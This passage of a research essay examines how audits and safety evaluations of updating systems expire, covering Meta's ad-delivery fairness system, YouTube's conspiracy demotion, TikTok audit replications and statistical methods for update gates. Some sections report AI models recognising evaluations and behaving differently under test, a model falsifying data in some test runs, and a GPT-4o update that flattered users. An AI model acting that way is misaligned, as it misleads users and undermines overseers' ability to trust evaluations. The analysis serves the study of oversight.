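Meta met every target in both periods, and Guidehouse also verified its compliance in the three periods between them. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023) presented the results on Meta's behalf as a step towards fairer advertising and announced that the company had extended the VRS to US employment and credit ads, an extension the settlement did not require.

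Guidehouse recalculated the figures from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its results matched Meta's exactly, which confirms the arithmetic. To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse also created artificial users and ads and ran them through Meta's process. In the first test, the privacy noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut the share of ads within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%. On average, the noise probably made Meta's performance look worse than it was, but it also made individual readings unreliable. For one artificial ad, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on the same impressions.

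Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, Guidehouse, with the department's consent. As Imana and colleagues point out, Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and received no information about costs, so it could not check Meta's totals or determine how the VRS affected advertisers' budgets.

### Running the same ad with and without the VRS

Imana and colleagues bought each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which turns the VRS on, and once undeclared. Advertisers must declare real housing ads, so the researchers instead used six ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. Each ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and White people and of men and women. Meta doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers chose Black voters from some areas and White voters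 from others, and inferred viewers' race from their location.

Repeating every test on three audiences gave 18 pairs of ads for race and 18 for sex. Without the VRS, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, variance was below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 ads without the VRS, so there was less to correct.

Those figures rest on an estimated baseline because Imana and colleagues couldn't obtain Meta's eligible ratios. They instead used the average audience of the ads that ran with the VRS, which was 42% Black and 45% male. This somewhat favors a finding of success, because ads tend to lie close to their own average. However, an independent check supports the estimate. Of the people Meta matched to accounts, about 43% were Black and 45% were men.

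Across all 36 pairs, the VRS also reduced the average number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. In four of the six pairs for the hair-product ad, which drew mostly Black women without the VRS, the ad reached fewer people in both groups once the VRS was on.

Meta could probably have avoided much of this loss. Imana and colleagues also split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the vast majority of comparisons, the four campaigns reached more people in each group than a single $20 VRS campaign. Most advertisers lack the data to split a budget this way, but Meta could do it for them with the estimates it already makes. Splitting the money equally does not guarantee equal impressions, so the method would still need checking.

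The researchers also declared the hair-product ad as an employment ad and as a credit ad. Its audience was 43–44% Black when it was declared as a housing ad, but 55–60% Black when it was declared as an employment or credit ad, which is close to the 60–65% without the VRS. Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to employment and credit ads and had published no targets for them. The result fits a system that corrects the skew mainly where somebody checks it, though one ad and three audiences are a small basis for judging the extension.

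### Three gaps in the terms

Imana and colleagues identify three ways in which Meta could meet the targets without giving more people access to housing.

Variance is calculated from impressions, so it doesn't reflect how many different people see an ad. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, its variance against an even baseline is zero. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see the ad.

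The targets also exclude ads with fewer than 300 impressions and give all others the same weight. An ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million, so a company could bring small ads within the limit and leave the largest ones alone. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this might matter using about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, which had received 1.3 billion impressions in total. The 10% limit for race allows 19% of ads to miss it. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions, compared with about 19% if they were chosen at random. The calculation shows what the rules allow, but the researchers don't show that Meta did this.

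The third gap is that the terms allow levelling down, where the better-served group loses and nobody gains. Suppose the ad's 700 impressions from men and 300 from women each went to a different person. The platform could bring its variance to zero by showing the ad to 500 men once and to the same 300 women an average of 1.67 times. The ad would still have 1,000 impressions, but it would reach 800 people instead of 1,000, and no additional women would see it.

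Other omissions have a similar effect. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, notes that the VRS covers only race and sex and does not address discrimination against people with a particular combination of the two. An ad whose audience was half Black men and half White women could have zero variance on both measures even though no Black woman saw it.

The baseline depends on earlier deliveries. Meta weights each eligible user by the total number of ads that person saw in the past 30 days. If equal numbers of men and women are eligible, but men saw 60 ads each and women 40, the eligible ratio is 60% men. An ad that follows this ratio has zero variance, although men see it 1.5 times as often as women. Because Meta recalculates the baseline from recent deliveries, a change in its wider ad system could also shift the target without anyone deciding to change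 it. Ebadolahi recommends setting fairness goals that don't depend on past delivery.

### How much of Meta's case is learning

Most of what happened with the VRS came from the operator, rather than from the other three possible sources of change (the learner, users and outside events). Meta and the Justice Department chose to count impressions and to weight all ads equally, so these gaps were present from the start. Meta also designed the multiplier. The limit on measured variance held and compliance improved over 20 months, so the intervention did not lose its effect.

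Learning may have contributed to the fall in reach. The module that adjusts bids learns from past data which adjustments reduce variance, and it could have come to favour cuts that shrink the audience. But outsiders know little about how the module works, and a 24-hour comparison can't show whether reach declined as the module learned or was lower from the start. To find out, somebody would need to repeat the paired ads over several months while Meta kept one copy of the module frozen.

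Special Ad Audiences come closer to routing around the constraint, because a tool that looks for similar people can replace a missing trait with correlated ones. But the audit took place after Meta had rebuilt the tool, so the persistent skew doesn't show whether the change worked briefly and then lost its effect or never worked much.

### After court oversight

Court oversight of the VRS was due to end on 27 June 2026, four years after the settlement took effect. The settlement's orders, the compliance reports and the court's enforcement authority applied only until then, unless the parties obtained an extension. It is unclear whether they did, or whether Meta still runs the VRS. The Justice Department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025) dates from January 2025, and Meta last updated its own account in December 2023.

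The paired ads suggest that housing ads would probably drift back towards their earlier skew if Meta turned the VRS off. The researchers ran the pairs at least a year after the VRS launched, and every undeclared ad in the race tests was still skewed by more than 10%. The VRS corrects the bids for the ads it covers, but there is no sign that the underlying predictions became less skewed. An overridden system can likewise resume its earlier behaviour when people stop overriding it.

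### YouTube's demotion of conspiracy videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those claiming the Earth is flat. The videos stayed online. By June the company reported that viewing time from such recommendations had fallen by more than 50%, and by December it reported a fall of 70%.

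Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, tracked the change from outside YouTube. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and collected the first 20 videos YouTube suggested watching next, for a total of more than 8 million recommendations. They analysed each day's 1,000 most recommended videos with a classifier that used titles, descriptions, transcripts and comments. In a test on 340 videos, 78% of those the classifier flagged were conspiratorial, and it caught 86% of the conspiratorial videos.

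The results depend on how one counts recommendations. Counted equally, conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of recommendations at their peak in late 2018 and about 3% at their low point in early June 2019. Faddoul and colleagues found this series mostly consistent with YouTube's figures. They also weighted each recommendation by the popularity of the video it appeared beside, because more people see a suggestion next to a popular video. MIT Technology Review reported that, by this measure, conspiracy recommendations were down about 70% from the time of the announcement in May 2019, but only 40% when the study came out. They had therefore doubled, from about 30% of their original level to 60%.

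Averaging over recommendations therefore hid a change that mattered more to viewers, much as counting every housing ad equally can hide what happens to the largest ones. The researchers collected the recommendations a logged-out visitor would get, so the study doesn't cover personalised ones. Its data come from the first year of one intervention, so they can't establish how YouTube's recommender behaves today.

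### Explaining the rebound

Before April 2019, ten channels accounted for more than 20% of all recommended conspiracy videos. Afterwards their share was below 0.5%, while the share from five other channels, including Fox News and the Science Channel, had risen from less than 0.5% to 25%. Most of these five channels carried both conspiracy videos and legitimate ones.

This resembles the feed with 30 slots, where undetected items filled the places of the demoted ones. If viewers' interest in conspiracies stayed the same after the ten channels disappeared from the recommendations, a ranker that learns from engagement could have learned to satisfy it with the remaining channels. Faddoul and colleagues don't offer this explanation. They suggest that video makers may have found ways around the moderation, that YouTube may have replaced manual checks with automatic ones, or that it may have relaxed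 its criteria because engagement fell or users complained.

Their evidence suggests that the operator was mainly responsible. Some conspiracy theories, including those about 9/11, almost vanished from the recommendations, and the researchers found no recommended conspiracy videos about the coronavirus, although many existed on the site. YouTube could evidently suppress a topic when it chose to. It also seemed to apply the demotion channel by channel, and the five rising channels appeared to be exempt. If so, those channels' conspiracy videos could have spread without the ranker learning anything new.

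Users and outside events could also have contributed. The five channels may have uploaded more conspiracy videos, which the study would have picked up quickly because it began from each channel's latest upload. The announcement came shortly after a surge in conspiracy videos, some of which might have faded without intervention. Comments had the most influence on the classifier's score, so some videos could also have scored as more conspiratorial because viewers of the demoted channels had moved to other channels and commented there.

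The rebound is therefore consistent with routing around the demotion but is weak evidence for it. YouTube could test whether learning contributed by looking only at videos already online in January 2019, because new uploads can't explain a rise in how often it recommended those videos. If the ranker's engagement estimates for them rose after the ten channels disappeared, and rose less in a copy of the ranker without the demotion, learning contributed to the rebound.

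## How an audit goes out of date

After YouTube's conspiracy recommendations rebounded, an audit from May 2019 would have been stale, meaning that its findings no longer described the system in use.

An audit can go out of date because updates change the system, because its users or content change, or because the operator fits the system to the audit. For example, a bank's loan model may approve men and women at nearly the same rate when a regulator checks it. Retraining may later give more weight to job titles, which widens the gap in approval rates. The model may instead stay the same while an advertising campaign brings in many part-time workers, whom the model tends to refuse. Or the bank may try a hundred versions on the regulator's sample of applicants and keep the one with the smallest gap, which may be small only in that sample. Freezing the model would stop the retraining, but it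 wouldn't keep the applicants the same or make the chosen version fairer outside the sample.

### Repeating the TikTok audits

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tested how well audit findings last by repeating two earlier studies of TikTok's "For You" feed, by Boeker and Urman and by Vombatkere and colleagues. They ran pairs of automated accounts in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman's audit. In each pair, one account watched videos passively while the other also did something that might personalise its feed, such as liking videos, following creators or watching some videos for longer. Each account went through 250 videos a day on four days.

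| | Earlier audits | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the user's country | Significant | Strong |
| Share of videos matching an account's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |
| Action with the most influence | Following a creator | Watching |
| Effect of watching more than 75% of a video | Little extra | Strong if the account watched it four times over |
| Similarity between the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically | 35% | 10% |

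The results on country and on matching videos held up, but the other three did not. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers ran some tests twice with new accounts and found no significant differences.

TikTok had changed between the audits. About one item in 20 was now a livestream and one in four was an advertisement, many more than before. The earlier accounts had looked for videos about a sports event that was long over, so Mosnar and colleagues had to choose new topics. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large platforms, had also come into force.

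Some of the differences may have come from the audits themselves. In some earlier tests, accounts watched a smaller share of the videos they were supposed to like than of the other videos, so the old finding about watching time may have been wrong from the start. The new finding about following also has a weakness. When Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing, apparently because the accounts had used the website instead of the mobile app, so the recommender may never have received them.

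The results also depended on how the researchers measured similarity. When they compared feeds by the share of hashtags in common, accounts in different countries were about a tenth as similar as accounts in the same country. When they counted a single shared hashtag as a match, the figures were about 65% for accounts in different countries and 80–90% for accounts in the same country.

Mosnar and colleagues conclude that findings from one-off audits often hold only in the short term. Their evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that nobody can assume such findings still hold. They measured at only two dates, so they can't say when a finding stopped being true. The earlier auditors hadn't released the videos shown to their accounts, so nobody can tell whether TikTok's algorithm changed or only its content. Repeating the work took about nine person-months. TikTok banned 20 of the accounts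 during or after the study, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers had to give up there.

### Separating updates from new content

An operator can separate these causes if it keeps old versions of the model and old requests. Suppose a recommender's rate of harmful suggestions is 10% in January and 16% in July. The operator runs both versions of the model on both months' requests:

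| Rate of harmful suggestions | January requests | July requests |
|---|---|---|
| January model | 10% | 13% |
| July model | 11% | 16% |

The January model would have reached 13% by July without any updates, so new users and content account for three of the six extra points. Updates account for the other three, although they add only one point on the January requests. The split is inexact because the updated model may have influenced what people post and request in July.

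Lavoura and colleagues used the same design to compare book recommenders before and after retraining. They define two scores:

stability = 1 − (old model's score on the old test − new model's score on the old test)

plasticity = new model's score on the new test − old model's score on the new test

A stability of 1 means retraining left the old result unchanged, and a higher value means it improved. A nearest-neighbour method, which recommends what similar readers liked, had a stability of 1.038 and a plasticity of 0.180. Matrix factorisation, which represents each reader and book as a short list of numbers, scored 0.989 and 0.283, and a neural network scored 1.008 and 0.276. Findings about one kind of algorithm may therefore stay valid longer than findings about another.

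These differences are small, however. The drop in stability for matrix factorisation amounts to about 16 of the 1,488 readers. The retraining data also included what those readers did in 2014, and the models were then tested on 2013 data, which may have inflated their scores. Lavoura and colleagues call the results preliminary and plan to add more datasets and measures such as fairness.

### The argument that evaluations of a learning assistant expire

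The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that safety evaluations of an AI assistant would expire if it learned from its users. The argument has five steps:

1. An evaluation describes the copy of the model that the evaluators tested.
2. A continually learning assistant changes its weights while people use it.
3. The weights that make it refuse dangerous requests are among those that change, and nothing shields them from updates.
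4. The updates follow what users reward, which may differ from what the evaluators checked.
5. After enough updates, the evaluation therefore describes a system that no longer exists.

The Initiative gives three examples involving its imaginary coding assistant. In one, evaluators find that the assistant has little ability to exploit software flaws, but it then learns more from security researchers who discuss such flaws for good reasons. In another, its refusals gradually erode. In the last, the assistant learns that formal, systematic questions usually come from evaluators and behaves more cautiously when it meets them. Constant testing might make this worse, because the test sessions could become part of the data it learns from.

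The argument is weakest between its fourth and fifth steps. Updates can change millions of weights without affecting the property that an evaluator measured, for instance when the assistant learns the commands of a new programming library. The argument is therefore a reason to recheck an old finding, but it doesn't show that the finding has become false. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) makes a similar point about users, who would be overloaded if developers told them about every change. The paper also rejects stopping updates altogether, because a system that never changes gradually stops fitting its surroundings.

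The Initiative also says that current AI rules assume a clear line between development and use, which is only partly true of the EU's AI Act. As Ferrario and Hatherley explain, the provider of a high-risk system must have it assessed again after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. But many retrainings fall below that threshold, and a long series of small updates could have a large effect without any one requiring a new assessment.

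Findings about frozen models also go out of date. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether OpenAI's model would refuse certain requests related to biological misuse. Variants with all their safeguards on refused throughout, but an early variant tested without the separate classifiers that normally screen requests rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every time. The whole assessment took less than three weeks, and none of the change came from users. OpenAI made this change in one step and could send the new variant back for testing, but there is no such obvious time to retest an assistant that updates after every conversation.

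### Updates that leave the audited result unchanged

For some properties, researchers have worked out which updates leave an audit's finding intact. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider an auditor who submits test cases to a model and uses its decisions to estimate the disparity, which is the difference between two groups' approval rates. Estimating the disparity to within ε from random cases takes a number of cases proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many.

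A good estimate for today's model may be a poor guide to later versions. Suppose a model rejects everyone in both groups, and one group has 200 possible applicants. The auditor checks 100 of them and correctly reports a disparity of zero. If a later version approves only the 100 the auditor didn't check, the disparity rises to 0.5, even though every answer the auditor recorded is still true.

Yan and Zhang therefore propose a stricter standard, which they call manipulation-proof. Every model that gives the same answers as the audited model on the auditor's test cases must have a disparity within ε of the auditor's estimate. The auditor keeps track of all the models consistent with the answers so far and chooses each new case to narrow them down. The audit stops when the highest and lowest disparities among the remaining models are at most 2ε apart, and the auditor reports the midpoint. The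 company can then switch to any of the remaining models, and the estimate will still be within ε of the true disparity.

The auditor has to know in advance what type of model the company uses, for example one that draws a straight line between approvals and rejections. If the company switches to another type, the guarantee no longer holds. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) reports that earlier work proved no strategy for choosing cases beats random sampling for very flexible types. The paper also calculates a minimum for how far a company could move the disparity after an audit. A larger audit lowers this minimum but doesn't bring it to zero.

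Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that the manipulation-proof standard nearly forbids updates. The auditor needs about as many test cases as it would take to reconstruct the model, so an updated model that gives the same answers on all of them is almost certainly nearly identical to the original. The objection is slightly overstated, since Yan and Zhang's best method can stop once it has determined the disparity, even if several different models remain possible. But a company that retrains every month would probably struggle to meet the standard. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) also tries to avoid reconstructing the model. Its auditor submits one person from each group at a time and never sees the model's individual predictions.

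Ajarra and Basu start from the updates that a company wants to make. The company tells the auditor which class of models it may switch to, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. The auditor doesn't need to know the current model's type and works from a random sample of its decisions. There are two possible goals:

- Weak auditing finds one model in the new class whose disparity matches the current model's as closely as the class allows, to within ε.
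- Strong auditing finds all the models in the new class that preserve the disparity to within ε. It must include no model that fails this test and leave out none that passes.

Ajarra and Basu use the term "prospect class" for the set of models that pass the audit. The company's model could change its decisions about many individual applicants and still stay within this set.

The number of cases the auditor needs depends on how many different patterns of approval the new class can produce. The VC dimension, a standard measure of this, is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is three, because a line can split three points in all eight ways. But an auditor of disparity can ignore some differences between patterns. If two of the points belong to one group and the third to the other, approving only the first point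 gives the same disparity as approving only the second, and approving all three gives the same disparity as approving none. That leaves five patterns to tell apart. Ajarra and Basu's measure, the SP dimension ("SP" for statistical parity), is the base-2 logarithm of this count, or about 2.3.

They prove that a class is weakly auditable exactly when its SP dimension is finite. The sample size must be at least proportional to the SP dimension divided by ε², and their method comes within a logarithmic factor of that minimum. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, but the reduction in sample size is modest, and the required sample still grows about as fast as the one needed to learn a model.

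In the experiments, the company wanted to replace a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with a neural network or a random forest. One dataset covered criminal defendants and the other covered school students. With 1,000 labelled cases, the method estimated to within half a percentage point the share of candidate models that preserved the disparity. Its error on the disparity itself was 0.023 for the defendants and 0.008 for the students. Ajarra and Basu write that this error stayed below their tolerance of 0.005, but both figures are above it.

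Strong auditing is impractical for an infinite class, so the experiments used a finite sample of candidate models. The measured share therefore depends on how the researchers drew that sample. The theory also covers only a single switch and assumes that the applicants stay the same. Ajarra and Basu leave repeated interaction and the monitoring of language models to future work. Even a complete list of acceptable models wouldn't ensure that a learner ends up with one, because the learner's updates follow the training signal.

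### How a system comes to fit its test

An auditor who keeps the same test cases for years can compare results over time, but the operator also learns something about those cases from each result. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues worked out how quickly this spoils a test set when people choose each new question based on earlier answers (*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, 2014).

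Suppose an auditor has 1,000 cases with yes-or-no answers. An operator submits 100 models that guess every answer by tossing a coin, and learns each one's score. By luck, some score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The operator reverses every guess made by the models that scored below 50%, then builds a new model that takes a majority vote of all 100. The new model will score about 60% on the auditor's cases but 50% on any others, because it is still guessing.

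Only the last submission depended on earlier answers, so one adaptive step was enough. Dwork and colleagues point to Kaggle competitions, where contestants repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a fixed test set. When the organisers evaluate the best entries on fresh data at the end, they often find that contestants had overfitted to the first set. An operator who tries every update on the same audit cases and releases only those that pass does something similar. At one release every five hours, the operator would run those cases about 1,750 times a year.

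The table shows how the required sample grows with the number of questions, m, if the answers are to remain equally accurate.

| Method | Sample grows with | Increase from 100 to 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance, exact scores | log m | 2 times |
| Adaptive questions, exact scores | m | 100 times |
| Adaptive questions, independent noise added to each score | √m × (log m)^1.5 | 28 times |

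Noise helps because the operator can no longer tell a lucky version from an unlucky one by a tiny difference in score. Dwork and colleagues use an idea from privacy research, adding enough noise that no single case has much effect on any answer. With more elaborate, coordinated noise, the sample needs to grow only two to three times, but the computation becomes impractical when each case has many attributes. Noise also makes the required sample grow faster as the auditor demands more accuracy, which is a drawback for small audits.

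All of these results assume that the test cases come from the population the auditor cares about. A perfectly protected test set from 2024 would still provide little information about applicants in 2026.

An AI assistant can also adapt to a test by recognising it, as in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's last example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) recommends that when a model reasons about how it will be graded in an evaluation, that evaluation should be treated much like one it saw during training. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, the figure was 50.6%.

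In one of Apollo's tests, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo considers such low rates weak evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the model often recognised the tests and partly because testing lasted only three days. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's next model showed more signs of recognising evaluations, and expects the trend to continue unless OpenAI changes course.

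These findings show that models recognise tests, but not that they learn to do so from users. Neither model learns from its conversations, so the habit must come from OpenAI's own training. Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra often considered that a scenario might be simulated, but could not tell how much this affected its actions. Realistic tests may reduce the problem. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding sessions as a test, the model reasoned about grading almost exactly as often as it did in real use.

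### Calculating a validity horizon

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wants regulators to require that each evaluation have a validity horizon, meaning the time or number of updates for which people can rely on its results. The Initiative doesn't say how to calculate the horizon, but this is simple if the audit measures a single number and somebody can guarantee a limit on how much each update changes it.

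Suppose an audit finds a disparity of 0.03, the legal limit is 0.10, and no update can change the disparity by more than 0.0005. Even if every update raises it by the maximum, reaching the limit takes

(0.10 − 0.03) / 0.0005 = 140 updates

At one update every five hours, the fastest pace reported for Composer, that is 700 hours, or 29 days.

This treats 0.03 as exact, but an audit based on a sample could have understated the disparity. Suppose the auditor sampled n people from each group and found approval rates of 50% and 47%. The standard error of the difference is √((0.5 × 0.5 + 0.47 × 0.53) / n). Adding 1.645 standard errors to 0.03 gives an upper limit that the true disparity will exceed only about 5% of the time.

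| People checked in each group | Upper limit for the disparity today | Updates before it could reach 0.10 | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.082 | 36 | 7.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.056 | 88 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 0.042 | 116 | 24 |
| Everyone | 0.030 | 140 | 29 |

With only 250 people in each group, the upper limit is already above 0.10, so the finding has no validity horizon at all.

The calculation is cautious because it assumes that every update changes the disparity in the same direction. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the disparity by 0.0005, the typical change after 140 updates would be only 0.006. A typical change of 0.07 would take 19,600 updates, or about 11 years. But an auditor shouldn't rely on the longer figure after an intervention, because updates that work around the intervention tend to change the disparity in the same direction.

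How long an audit stays valid depends on who can guarantee the limit of 0.0005. An outside auditor who has tested one version can't guarantee it, because later versions depend on data that don't exist yet. A record of small past changes doesn't guarantee it either, since the next update may use a new data source or a different learning rate.

The operator is in a better position because it can run the old and new versions on the same requests before each release and count the decisions that differ. If no more than 0.025% of decisions change in each group, neither approval rate can move by more than 0.00025, so the disparity can't move by more than 0.0005. With a million requests from each group, that allows 250 changed decisions per group. Small, frequent updates might stay within this limit, but a monthly retraining probably wouldn't. A regulator would need access to the comparison, or it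 would have to trust the operator's count.

Such a check covers only the requests the operator used. If different people apply next month, the disparity can change without any update to the model, so an audit of even a frozen model will eventually go out of date. An auditor should therefore state how long the finding holds, as both a number of updates and a date, and treat it as expired when either limit is reached. A new audit resets both limits, but repeated audits need statistical tests designed for repetition.

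## Which updates to allow

An operator that compares versions before each release still has to decide which updates to allow. It can freeze the system, collect updates into scheduled releases, test each update at an update gate, or agree in advance with a regulator on which kinds of change to allow.

| Approach | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | All further learning, including any routing around that hasn't happened yet | Habits the system has already learned, and changes in users, content or thieves' methods | The system gets less accurate as conditions change |
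| Scheduled releases | Nothing for good, but routing around waits for the next release | Anything the system learns between releases | Slower improvement |
| Update gate | Updates that clearly worsen a tested result | Untested harms, and losses too small to fail the test | Test data, and delays to good updates |
| Changes approved in advance | New inputs, purposes or training methods outside the plan | Routing around through the ordinary retraining that the plan permits | A new review for each unforeseen change |

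### Freezes and rollbacks

Freezing updates protects an intervention best if the freeze and the intervention start on the same day. In the 30-slot feed, a ranker that stops updating on the day of the demotion keeps the number of borderline posts at zero. If the safety staff freeze it only after it has learned that the undetected posts draw 9%, the feed keeps all 25 of them.

To remove those posts, the staff could roll the ranker back to its first-day parameters. They can't reset only the estimates that cause the trouble, because those estimates belong to posts that the detector misses, so the rollback also discards everything useful the ranker has learned since. If updates then resume on the same kind of data, the ranker will learn the same thing again, so the rollback only gives the staff time to improve the detector or change the reward. A rollback also can't reverse changes outside the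 model, such as which accounts X's users followed while the feed algorithm was on.

Freezing a fraud model has a further drawback because thieves can see which payments go through, and a method that works against a fixed model today will keep working. Suppose thieves attempt 1,000 frauds a week, and the bank's model stops 80% of those that use methods in its training data but none that use newer methods. Each week, 5% of the thieves switch to a new method. The frozen model stops 800 frauds a week at first, 652 after four weeks and 432 after 12.

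If the bank learned about every fraud immediately, retraining every four weeks would bring the number stopped each week back to 800 each time. But if it has to wait eight weeks for cardholders' disputes, much as Stripe did, even a freshly retrained model has learned only from frauds that are at least eight weeks old. It stops 531 frauds a week at first, falling to 432 before the next retraining. Retraining every day would keep the number at about 531, so in this example the bank would gain more from getting labels sooner than from retraining more often.

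The 5% is invented, and companies seldom publish how much fraud a delayed retraining lets through. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) reports measurements from other fields. For a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, the average loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years. A model trained on Yelp reviews from January 2008 predicted reviewers' star ratings with an average error of 0.85 stars, which rose to 1.15 by 2018. The hospital figure probably understates the decline, because the dates in the hospital's data had been randomly shifted to protect patients' privacy. Unlike patients and reviewers, fraudsters try to defeat the model, so a frozen fraud model would probably deteriorate faster.

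### Scheduled releases

A release schedule changes when a system learns something, but not what it learns. If the social network retrained its ranker once a month, the undetected posts would stay out of the feed for a month and then enter it together.

A slower release schedule gives overseers fewer versions to check. An operator that releases every five hours has about 1,750 versions to test in a year, compared with 12 for one that releases monthly. If every proposed update were harmful and testing wrongly passed 5% of them, the faster schedule would let through about 88 harmful updates a year, and the monthly one fewer than one on average. These counts don't measure total harm, because a monthly update can do more damage than a five-hourly one. But staff can read sample outputs and run slow tests on 12 versions, which is hardly possible with 1,750.

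### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

An update gate can catch only the problems that somebody has decided to measure. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users excessively, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The restoration took about a day.

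In early May, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update because the other results were good. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on users' approval, as did the new reward, so a model that had learned to please its users would tend to do well on both.

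OpenAI then said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to add tests for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions and let some volunteers try new versions early. GPT-4o did not learn during conversations, so this was a failure of scheduled releases trained partly on user feedback. Cursor runs a similar process for Composer many times a week. It tests each version before release, but has less time to notice that something seems wrong.

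The gate for the 30-slot feed could pass a bad update for the same reason. If it counts borderline posts with the same detector the network uses for the demotion, it will find none in a feed that contains 25. To find them, the network would need people to label a random sample of the feed's posts.

### How small losses add up

A system can deteriorate through a series of updates that each pass a gate, even if the gate measures the right thing. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They judged each version by its sensitivity, the share of sick people it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears.

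An update rarely improves both measures, so a gate that accepted no loss at all would block many useful changes. Feng and colleagues therefore allow a small loss, called the non-inferiority margin and written ε. A new version f′ is an acceptable replacement for an old version f if two conditions hold:

- for every measure, score of f′ ≥ score of f − ε;
- for at least one measure, score of f′ > score of f.

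Because the true scores are unknown, the gate tests the hypothesis that the update is unacceptable and approves the update only if the data are strong enough to reject that hypothesis.

The operator also has to choose which old version to use for the comparison. Suppose the first model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the margin is one percentage point. Each update lowers one measure by a point and raises the other by 0.1 points, alternating which one it lowers. Assume that the gate measures both without error and compares each update with the latest version.

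| Updates so far | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| 2 | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 89.2% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| 10 | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| 20 | 81.0% | 81.0% |

Every update passes, because one measure falls by no more than the margin and the other rises. But after 20 updates the system misses 190 of every 1,000 sick people, up from 100 at the start. Statisticians who study drug trials call this gradual decline bio-creep, and it can occur when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one.

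If the gate compares each update with the first model, the second update fails, because 89.1% is below 90% on both measures. The choice of baseline matters for the feed too. If a gate lets each version show at most two more borderline posts than the version before, the feed can go from none to 25 in 13 releases. If the gate used the first-day feed as the baseline instead, no version could show more than two.

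If updates are compared only with the first model, an update can undo much of the system's later improvement and still pass. For example, if a model has risen from 70% to 90% on both measures, a later version at 75% still beats the original. An overseer who wants to preserve a correction could instead compare updates with the first corrected version, so that an update can't return to the earlier behaviour and still pass.

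### Two policies that limit bad approvals

Feng and colleagues propose comparing each update with every version the gate has approved so far, and they call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to any of them. In the example, the gate would approve the first update and reject the second, leaving the system at 89% and 90.1%.

Their first error rate, the bad approval count, is the expected number of bad approvals in a window of recent releases. The policy that controls it works in four steps:

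1. The operator sets a limit, for instance an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds.
2. Each proposed update receives part of this limit as its error allowance, the largest chance the gate will accept of approving the update wrongly. Shared equally among 15 updates, the limit gives each one about 1.3%.
3. The gate compares the update with earlier versions from the oldest to the newest and stops at the first failure. An update that fails can stay under consideration for a few rounds while more data arrive.
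4. When a test drops out of the window, its allowance becomes available for new updates.

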